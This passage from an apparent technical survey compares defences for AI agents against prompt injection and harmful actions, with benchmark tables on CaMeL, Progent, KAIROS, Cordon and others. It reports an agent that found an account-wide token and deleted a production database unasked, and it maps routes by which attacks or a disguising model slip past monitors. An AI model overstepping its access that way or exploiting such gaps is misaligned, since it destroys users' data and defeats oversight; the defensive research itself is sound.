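| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

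Averaged over the four groups, policy checks cut completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES was 16 points ahead of an ordinary agent under the same checks, instead of 8.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a task completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. A later version of CaMeL's own paper reports 77%, compared with 84% without the defence. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed only 49 of the 97 tasks. The loss in task completion therefore depends a great deal on how well the model plans, and on the policies.

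Progent has the best reported figures. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, again with GPT-4o, while task completion stayed about level. Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% with a setting that approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore refused nothing in that run, and the whole reduction came from the model writing sensible rules. The first set of rules, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a careful person reviewed the rules.

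These results are also mostly for old models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, but in only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The newest models may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large competition that the paper cites, people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model.

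### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a task can fail at the last step, after the others have run. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole plan. CaMeLoT adds a check after the planning model has written the program and before any tool runs.

It translates the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the plan, and notes at each state which tools have run and which arguments come from untrusted sources. A model checker then searches all paths for a violation. For the cleanup task, a developer might require a snapshot before any deletion:

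$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_delete} \Rightarrow \text{snapshot\_called})$$

The letters $\mathbf{AG}$ mean "on all paths, in every state". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planning model as feedback for a new attempt, before anything has happened that would need to be undone.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies. In the cleanup plan, CaMeLoT could establish that a snapshot comes first, but not which files the listing will return. It treats every uncertain value as untrusted and assumes that any branch or loop might go either way, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because a rejected plan usually requires only one more round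 of planning.

They also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified CaMeL rejected one. They had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result demonstrates the new kind of rule but gives little evidence of how often anyone needs it.

### When one agent instructs another

Many products now have a main agent that hands parts of a task to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL. When the main agent includes a database summary, correctly labelled as untrusted, in its instructions for a second agent, that agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request. The label is lost, and the second agent has no information from which to restore it.

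The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and data. The instructions go to the second agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The data travel separately, with their labels, and that model never reads them.

Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but every attack that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL used this gap, and an attacker who knew about it would target it. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest.

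### Tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance

The most serious practical objection is that in some tasks each step depends on the last. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Nobody can tell which tools the agent needs until the email has been read. Debugging is similar, since the next command depends on the error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks under CaMeL to the model having to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

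An agent with narrow authority can still adapt to what it finds, within limits. Its plan can contain branches for the cases the model foresees. FIDES lets the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions. Progent can ask for wider permissions, and only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo did so. That is a tolerable number of prompts, but the approval step may add little protection, since Anthropic's testers seldom refused dangerous commands. None of these methods can let an agent act freely on whatever it finds, because planted instructions exploit that freedom.

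### Who writes the policies

Someone also has to supply the policies and labels. CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in companies with hundreds of tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's hand-written policies remain error-prone and that a hostile tool result may lead its update mechanism to loosen them. The solver guards against such loosening only if the person approving expansions rejects some of them.

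Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. Mistakes are easier to spot with handles, because whoever opens the build cache and passes on the handle sets the whole policy in one line.

### Harm within the authority granted

The script can still use its handle to the cache to delete a file that took two days to compute, and a planted line in the log can still make the summary false or empty. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Progent's scope, such as a hotel listing that persuades the agent to choose the attacker's hotel from several valid ones. Narrow authority limits the damage, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining damage is acceptable.

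CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. If an employee pastes in somebody else's prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, the planning model will include uploading the credentials in its plan. A label that restricts who may read the credentials could still stop the upload, if somebody has set one.

### Code that runs outside the interpreter

CaMeL's interpreter can follow data only through the plan it executes. If the plan is a single shell tool call that runs `python cleanup.py`, the interpreter has the command string and the output, but no record that the script read the log or opened a connection. Nikolaou and colleagues also treat tool calls as black boxes. Progent can also run as a proxy between an agent and its tool servers, but in that mode it does not cover tools built into the agent.

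This gap is bigger for coding agents than the AgentDojo figures suggest, because they do much of their work in a shell. Running the script with handles or in a sandbox, and giving its output the strictest label of anything it could have read, can close part of the gap. That label may be stricter than necessary, but less so when the script can reach fewer files. If the script could read only the build cache, its output would have a harmless label and the agent could post it. Tether's record of system calls, described earlier, could narrow the label further by basing it only on the files the script opened.

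Even inside the interpreter, the labels miss some flows. A plan might set a variable to "failed" if the log contains a certain word and to "passed" otherwise. The variable then reveals something about the log, although no text was copied. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter can leave such a variable labelled as trusted, and that multi-CaMeL has the same fault. FIDES tracks only direct flows, because a rule against all indirect ones would forbid nearly every outgoing call after the agent had handled private data. Tallam and Miller add that information can also leak through timing, error messages and the number of times a loop runs. A storage key would leak through these routes a few bits at a time, whereas `cleanup.py` posted the whole key in one message.

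## Simulating, holding back and undoing effects

Deciding whether to approve what `cleanup.py` does within its authority is easier when the person can see the effects, such as a list of the files it would delete. A developer can have a model predict the effects, have the real system do a dry run, hold the effects back until somebody approves them, or let them happen and undo the bad ones.

| Procedure | What it assumes | When the real result differs |
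|---|---|---|
| Prediction by a model | The model knows how the tools behave and what state they start from | The model lacks a fact, such as a directory's contents, or loses track over several steps |
| Dry run by the real system | The program does the same thing twice, and nothing it depends on changes in between | Somebody edits a file, or the program depends on the date |
| Staging | Every effect goes to a copy or a queue, and the agent can work without real replies | The original changes in the meantime, or a service rejects the queued request |
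| Undoing afterwards | An inverse exists, and somebody with the right permissions notices in time | Other people have already seen or used the result |

### Predicting effects with a model

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 imitated 36 sets of tools so that researchers could test agents on risky tasks without connecting them to real accounts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing this way took about 15 minutes, versus about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. That is good enough for a test, where a false alarm only wastes some of a researcher's time, but a check on live actions with the same error rate would interrupt a lot of harmless work. The 68.8% figure also doesn't account for failures that the simulation missed.

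A simulator can also get the tools wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools against 50 recorded exchanges with the office application Lark. A simulator built from the documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes, which matters because agents often use error messages to choose their next step. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites research in which models' predictions of a program's execution got worse as more updates depended on one another. For `cleanup.py`, a model that had read the script and its settings file could predict which directory the script would clear, but it would have to guess the directory's contents.

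Newer systems use prediction to check live agents. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the consequences of each proposed action and feeds the risks back into the agent's decisions. It recognised long-term risks better than guardrails that only react to the current action, but it depends on the model's reasoning and on a good safety policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that predicting the consequences of every action can take a lot of computation.

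*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. The scores below are for digital workflows and run from 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Keeping to the rules: no prediction | Optional prediction | Compulsory check | Task completion: no prediction | Compulsory check |
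|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents follow the rules more closely, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three models.

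It is also doubtful that the predictions caused the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, its rule-keeping score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. With inverted predictions, Qwen scored 90.1 for keeping to the rules but only 13.7 for completing tasks. An agent that does little breaks few rules, so part of the gain probably came from blocking more actions.

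Better forecasts may not be enough either. Zhao and colleagues also ran each candidate action in a sandbox and gave Qwen the actual result instead of a prediction. Its rule-keeping score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, because violations still occurred later in the task. The models also forecast poorly beyond the next step. They missed many of the risky steps, though their overall accuracy often stayed high because most steps are harmless.

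### Dry runs by the real system

A dry run uses the real program and the real files, so nobody has to guess what a directory contains. Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, can run a command on a copy-on-write view of the workspace, so the command reads the real files but its changes go to a separate directory. Sandlock can then list the changes and discard them. A dry run of `cleanup.py` would include the datasets, which a fresh container would lack. A hostile program might still detect the dry run and behave differently.

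Sandlock captures changes to files but not network traffic. If the script can reach the chat service during the dry run, it really posts the storage key. If the developer blocks the network, the script may stop at the failed connection, and the list will leave out anything the script would have done afterwards.

The real run may also differ from the dry run. Let $f(a, s)$ be the effects of action $a$ when the system is in state $s$. The dry run yields $f(a, s_0)$ and the real run yields $f(a, s_1)$. The two are certain to match only if $a$ has no random element and everything it depends on is the same in both states. `cleanup.py` breaks this condition even if nobody changes the files, because it deletes those older than thirty days. If the developer approves the list in the evening and runs the script the next morning, a few more files will be old enough to delete.

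Thieves have exploited this gap in cryptocurrency wallets. Many wallets simulate a transaction on the current state of the blockchain and show the user the expected change in balance. The preview matters because nobody can normally reverse the transaction. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft, reported in January 2025, in which a user lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. The preview had shown a tiny gain, but the state that determined the outcome then changed, and the user signed about 30 seconds later. The simulation may have been accurate for the state it started from.

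Previews still have some value. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January*, Scam Sniffer attributed $471,000 of that month's losses to this method, so the one theft probably accounts for nearly all of that $471,000. Victims lost most of the rest in other ways.

Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh the simulation before critical operations and display its age. Refreshing shortens the gap between simulation and execution, but the state can still change in that time. It is safer for the system to refuse to proceed if the result would differ from the one approved. For the cleanup, this would mean deleting exactly the files on the approved list instead of running the script again.

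### Cordon's shadow state and effect outbox

With staging, the approved changes take effect directly, without a second run. Chen and colleagues built Cordon on this principle. It treats the whole task as a transaction, a long-established database method in which a group of changes either all take effect or are all discarded.

Cordon sends file writes and deletions to a *shadow state*, a private version of the workspace. Later commands read from it, so the agent can build on its own changes without altering the real files. Cordon holds messages and calls to outside services in an *effect outbox*, along with their destination and a record of the data they came from.

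At the end of the task, Cordon examines the shadow state and the queued messages together. In the cleanup case, it could trace the storage key into the queued message. If the transaction passes, Cordon writes a list of the intended changes, checks that the staged files still match it, and applies the changes. It gives each outgoing message an identifier to avoid sending it twice after a crash. If the transaction fails, Cordon discards the shadow state and cancels the messages.

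Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which contained a policy violation. An unprotected agent committed the violation in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 violations. Software imitating existing kinds of defence stopped 14, detected 5 only after the effect had occurred, and missed 26.

The researchers built both the test suite and the imitations of competing defences, and they chose risks that arise across several steps, which Cordon was built to catch. A system that refused everything would also have scored 45 out of 45, but their tests on harmless tasks largely rule out that explanation for Cordon's score. On part of one standard benchmark, task success was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on part of another it was 100% either way. Harmless tasks that closely resemble the risky ones would have been a harder test.

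In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed step in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent's task could continue every time. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences from the original files, mainly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the task could not continue in any trial. When Git's clean command was added, the task could continue in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git doesn't ordinarily store all file permissions. A developer who relies on Git to undo an agent's work should also keep a separate snapshot.

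Cordon works at the level of tool calls, which limits what it can do with scripts. It runs a command on a copy of the workspace and collects the file changes afterwards, so it would stage the deletions in `cleanup.py`. But it blocks the network for such commands by default, so the script would fail to connect to the chat service and its message would never reach the outbox. For tools that need the network, Cordon allows listed hosts through a proxy and records the traffic, apparently without holding it. For Cordon to hold the summary, the agent would have to post it with a separate messaging tool.

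### Counting the staged deletions

In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, which resembles the loss of the datasets, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted workspace, so a sandbox would not have stopped it. Cordon counted the staged deletions, found more than its policy allowed, and discarded them all.

Suppose that `cleanup.py` has staged 412 deletions, 371 of them in `build/cache` and 41 in `build/datasets`. With a limit of 100, Cordon would block even a correct run. With a limit of 500, it would allow the harmful one. The location of the files is more informative than their number. If $D$ is the set of staged deletions and $C$ is the set of files in the cache, a better rule would approve the deletions automatically only if

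$$D \setminus C = \emptyset$$

Here $D \setminus C$ contains the 41 datasets, so the developer receives a list of 41 names, which is much easier to judge than a script. Correct runs produce no list, so the developer is less likely to start approving lists by reflex. The check can also wait until the set is complete, whereas some ransomware monitors count changes to live files, so files are lost during the count.

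The developer may approve the whole list, because they wanted the old datasets gone but forgot to mention it. Otherwise the simplest response is to discard all the changes, correct the path and run the script again. Approving only the 371 cache files would save time, but the script has already reported "Freed 14 GB", which would no longer be true. The harness would have to tell the agent which deletions did not happen, or the agent might repeat the wrong figure in the chat.

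### How KAIROS defers a decision

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put the staging below the tool interface, so that it also covers whatever a script does. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine. Its only routes out are the working directory, the network and the terminal through which it receives the task. Each effect goes through these steps:

1. If a rule written by the operator forbids the effect, KAIROS refuses it.
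2. Otherwise, KAIROS checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or destination, come from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to that destination. If both are true, it releases the effect immediately.
3. It defers everything else. It stages a file change in a layer on top of the real directory, where the agent can already use it. It stalls a request that changes something on another server and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
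4. Some requests are blocking because the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page. KAIROS cannot defer these, so it needs a decision before sending them.
5. The agent continues working, and KAIROS holds later effects together with the deferred one.
6. An oracle, which can be a language model or a person, examines the user's task, the deferred effects, the origin of their values and the record of events so far. It releases or refuses each deferred effect.
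7. KAIROS carries out what the oracle released, discards the rest and tells the agent what did not happen.

A refusal in step 1 is final, and only deferred effects reach the oracle. If its answer makes no sense or the call to it fails, KAIROS treats this as a refusal.

Waiting is useful because evidence may turn up later. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outsider's setup guide and installs a Git hook. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would obstruct ordinary work. KAIROS defers the change, and when the agent next commits code, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. KAIROS blocks the attempt, which the oracle can use as good evidence for discarding the hook.

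To determine where a value came from, KAIROS compares text. Let $T$ be the set of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, including the user's request. A value $x$ counts as trusted if

$$\exists\, t \in T : \text{norm}(x) = \text{norm}(t)$$

where $\text{norm}$ puts text in lower case and removes spaces. If the agent rewords a trusted value, KAIROS no longer recognises it and defers the effect, which only causes delay. For sensitive data the mistake is more serious. KAIROS searches outgoing effects for text from sensitive sources, so if the agent disguises a secret, KAIROS may release it.

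Hempel and colleagues therefore make two separate claims. The first is about confinement. Every effect goes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They claim this even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the virtual machine and the monitor are sound. The second is about authorization, the goal of releasing only what the user would permit. It relies on the oracle's judgement and on the assumption that the agent does not deliberately disguise values. A hijacked agent might satisfy this assumption, but a misaligned model pursuing its own goal might well not.

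In the cleanup case, KAIROS would probably defer the deletions because the file names do not appear in the developer's request. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so the oracle would have to decide on the deletions before KAIROS handled the chat message. If the developer had marked the build log as sensitive and the chat service as not cleared for it, KAIROS would defer the message too. If nobody had marked the log, KAIROS would treat the storage key as public text and could release it.

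### KAIROS compared with CaMeL and Progent

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. They compared it with CaMeL and Progent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
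| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything it would defer | No measurable difference from KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last row shows that the policy provided the security, while deferral and the oracle doubled the number of completed tasks. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of those it received. Releasing most effects without the oracle also helped limit token use, and KAIROS used 17.7% more tokens than the agent alone.

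The comparison may understate what the other two systems can do. Both did better in their developers' tests, which used other models. In this test, no human was available to approve blocked actions, and each configuration ran only once. CaMeL was still the safest choice here, so it could suit a short task with high stakes.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the steps as it goes, KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, it completed 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for the unprotected agent. Progent stopped as many attacks but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Hempel and colleagues left out CaMeL because it needs the whole plan at the start. Under attack, KAIROS completed 37.1% of the tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 55.5%. Later steps sometimes depended on something that KAIROS was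 still holding.

AutoDojo uses an attacker that rewrites its planted instructions over six rounds. Against KAIROS, 8.8% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% without a defence. This attacker learns only whether each attempt worked, so an attacker who knew the oracle and could practise against it would probably do better. The successful attacks involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

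All of these results come from benchmarks that simulate their tools in memory, not from the real boundary around the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for KAIROS. Each event included the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. In actual use, KAIROS receives only file operations and web requests, which make it harder to tell what an action means, so it would probably defer more often. The benchmarks also contain no attack made up of steps that each look legitimate, such as the Git hook attack, so the main argument for waiting remains untested.

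Hempel and colleagues measured the delay on the real boundary. KAIROS added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, far less time than an agent's model takes to produce its next command.

### Undoing effects afterwards

Undoing needs no decision in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It is also the only option left when a harmful effect has passed every check.

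Deleting the agent's last few steps from its conversation does not reverse a file write or a request, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. To reverse these effects, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes restoring a snapshot where the system keeps versions, and otherwise running a compensating action, which offsets the original action. If several agents share the same files, restoring everything could also erase the work of agents that did nothing wrong, so the system needs a record of which task changed what.

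*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a mistaken notification, which recipients have still read even if a cancellation follows. It also classes a completed financial settlement and the deletion of an account's archives as irreversible, and recommends marking such steps clearly to avoid giving users a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

Compensation goes back to *sagas*, a 1987 database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action. SagaLLM, described in *POLAR* (2026), plans the compensating actions before the agent starts work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *POLAR* itself derives the steps for undoing an action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if its reversibility score is too low. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that compensating actions can fail too.

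It can also be unclear whether there is anything to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an action may have taken effect even when a web service returns an error. For example, a payment may have gone through even though the confirmation was lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

Recovery can cause the same problem. *ACRFence* (2026) tested what happens when an agent's software restores an earlier checkpoint after the agent has already acted on an outside system. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The remedy is to permanently record such effects outside the checkpoint and reuse the recorded result. There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism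 in only 27 of 435 works.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists facts that tool descriptions usually leave out: the inverse of an action, who may carry it out, what it costs and how long it remains possible. For the datasets, the inverse is restoring a backup, which is possible until the backup system deletes its old copies. Leaking the storage key has no inverse. The developer can delete the message, but should above all revoke the key to prevent further use. Neither step retrieves data that someone may already have downloaded.

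### An agent deletes a production database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and the company had to rely on recovery. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing.

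Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume through Railway's API. The token was valid for the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for single projects. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had apparently decided that this would help fix something unrelated.

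The request had valid credentials, so Railway's servers handled it like any other. Deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. This was also a failure of complete mediation, because Railway had a suitable protection but did not apply it to every route to deletion.

Accounts differ on whether the backups were deleted. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the same call also deleted the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his criticism that Railway stored them on the same volume as the live data and required no confirmation. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere for disasters. Railway had an obvious interest in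 this version, but it did recover the database, with all of the customer's data, according to Abdelwahab. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, however the request arrives. Because the service that owns the data does this staging, it applies to every caller with a valid token, including an agent that has avoided all the checks on the developer's machine. Teams should prefer services that offer such a delay, and should check that it covers API requests too. The delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time, so the service should also alert a person whom the agent cannot impersonate.

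In May 2026, another customer, danniel-porto, reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had deleted a database without a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the agent had only staged the deletion and that the change had since been discarded, so the data seems to have been safe.

### Effects that nobody can stage

A request for information can itself cause harm, because its web address can carry private data. KAIROS treats fetching a page as blocking, so if the policy doesn't settle the request, the oracle has to decide without any later evidence. Rollback also can't undo the reading of a secret. KAIROS can discard a file that the agent wrote, but whatever the agent has read stays in the model's context.

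Other actions need a real reply. If an agent books a flight and then has to enter the booking number in a visa form, a stand-in reply does not contain the number. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. This drop is plausible, though tasks with more holds may also have been harder in other ways. Many outside services also cannot prepare an action and confirm it later. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists such services among the main obstacles to treating an agent's work as a transaction.

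Physical and social consequences happen outside any system that keeps copies. A developer can hold a message and read it before it is sent, but cannot test it on a copy of the recipient. Once a colleague has acted on a false summary, a correction may come too late. Delaying a message can also do harm, for example if it warns of an outage.

Finally, some harm appears only after the decision. A staged source file may look fine on the day of approval but contain a bug that corrupts data a month later. In Hempel and colleagues' example, the oracle could recognise the planted hook because the hook ran while KAIROS was still holding the change. If the hook had done nothing until the following week, the oracle would not have had that evidence.

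## Combining the checks and measuring what they cover

A developer could use a permission rule, a sandbox, a proxy and a staging system together to protect the datasets and the storage key from `cleanup.py`. How much this helps depends on which of the agent's actions reach each check and whether the checks miss the same harmful actions, both of which the developer can measure.

### Fifteen paths from the agent to an effect

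With guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and compared eight placements for a check. One has no check. Three use a gateway for calls to tool servers. The simplest gateway handles only calls over HTTP, a stricter one adds a block on direct network connections, and the strictest also carries the traffic of tool servers on the same machine. Three are inside the harness: its own permission system, that system plus a gateway, and a separate policy engine. The eighth is in the kernel.

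In the table, "yes" means the action crosses the check, and "depends" means the answer varies with the installation. The three harness placements have the same entries, so they share a column.

| Path | Strictest gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| 2. A file or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | Yes |
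| 3. A program that the harness starts and waits for | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A direct network connection | Blocked | No | Yes |
| 5. A request to a local helper that acts or passes it on | No | No | Yes |
| 6–8. Calls to tool servers over HTTP, pipes or other local channels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| 10. Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
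| 11. A job handed to a scheduler or container service | No | No | Depends |
| 12. A background process that outlives the tool call | No | No | Yes |
| 13. An effect of the model's output without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| 14. A request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| 15. A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

No check placed above the kernel covers paths 2, 5, 11, 12 and 15. A developer who adds a gateway to a harness check gets more information about tool calls but still leaves these five paths unchecked. A kernel check covers 13 paths but cannot cover tools that work only in memory, which a harness check can cover.

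The result for path 2 may be too pessimistic for some harnesses. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's own file tools as an example of this path, but Claude Code's permission rules apply to those tools.

### What real controls checked

Toyoda and colleagues then ran real controls on a set of 15 actions. These actions used only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over pipes, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The entries for the other 11 paths are based on analysis alone. The test software replayed the same actions in every run, without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded events in the kernel.

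Harness permissions combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes, process launches, network connections and access to credentials. ActPlane, the only kernel-level control in the test, also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because its hooks did not cover them. The figure of 13 paths assumes a hook wherever one is needed, so it is a poor guide to any particular product's coverage.

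Together, the two runs checked 14 of the 15 actions. This supports pairing a check in the harness with one in the kernel, although nobody ran both at once.

An action counts as checked if it reaches the check, whatever the check then decides. So a harness check covers the launch of `cleanup.py`, even though the check receives only the text `python cleanup.py`. Coverage is necessary for a correct decision but doesn't make one likely.

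### Full coverage with wrong decisions

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often checks make mistakes on commands they do receive. They made 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

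Their own system, Caper, runs each command once in a container without network access and records its system calls. A language model, the approver, receives a summary of the effects along with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the container and gives the agent a reason for the rejection.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
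|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the approver reduced harm mainly by refusing many tasks, including most of the safe twins. Predictions reduced harm further, but the approver still wrongly blocked just as many safe tasks because the predictions left it uncertain. It could distinguish a dangerous task from its safe twin only when it had the observed effects.

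Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the twins. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and approver model, harm fell to 6.9%. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so auto mode might have done better with the model Anthropic uses. The harm in these tasks was also deliberately hidden. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the same replacement reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Each system ran each task once, and no attacker adapted to Caper.

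### Protection and lost work

Another way to judge a layer is to switch it on and off. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine security settings in six coding harnesses, using the same model throughout. They used 23 coding tasks with misleading or malicious material planted around them, and scored attacks separately from completed work.

Blocking the network reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task success fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode reduced the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.8%, but task success fell by 34 points. Lists of allowed commands and lists of forbidden commands both reduced successful attacks, although the allowed lists slightly lowered task success. Task success rose with the forbidden lists. Letting the agent skip confirmations also raised task success, but it increased the attack success rate from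 29.2% to 95.6%.

The starting rates differ too much to rank these settings. Testing with a fixed set of attacks also makes command lists look more effective than they are, because an attacker can try to reword a command to get past the list. The losses from network blocking and read-only mode are easier to interpret. Both settings remove an ability that attacks and ordinary tasks use, so a developer should restore access to the particular host or directory that the task needs.

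### The layers compared

The figures below show what kind of trouble to expect from each layer. They come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the layers.

| Layer | What it receives | Resistance to obfuscation | What it misses | False blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | Nothing about the action; it limits what any action can reach | High | Harm within the grant | Tasks that need more than the grant | Preparing handles, tokens and policies |
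| Sandbox for files and system calls | Paths, operations and numeric arguments | High | Contents and intent | Tasks that need other files or calls | About 5 ms per command with Sandlock |
| Network limits | The destination, or the whole request after decryption | High for destinations, low for contents | Harm through an allowed service | Task success down 24.5 points with no network at all | A proxy, and certificates if it decrypts |
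| Fixed text rules | The command | Low | Scripts and equivalent commands | 28 of 76 borderline runs in *ActPlane*'s test | Almost none |
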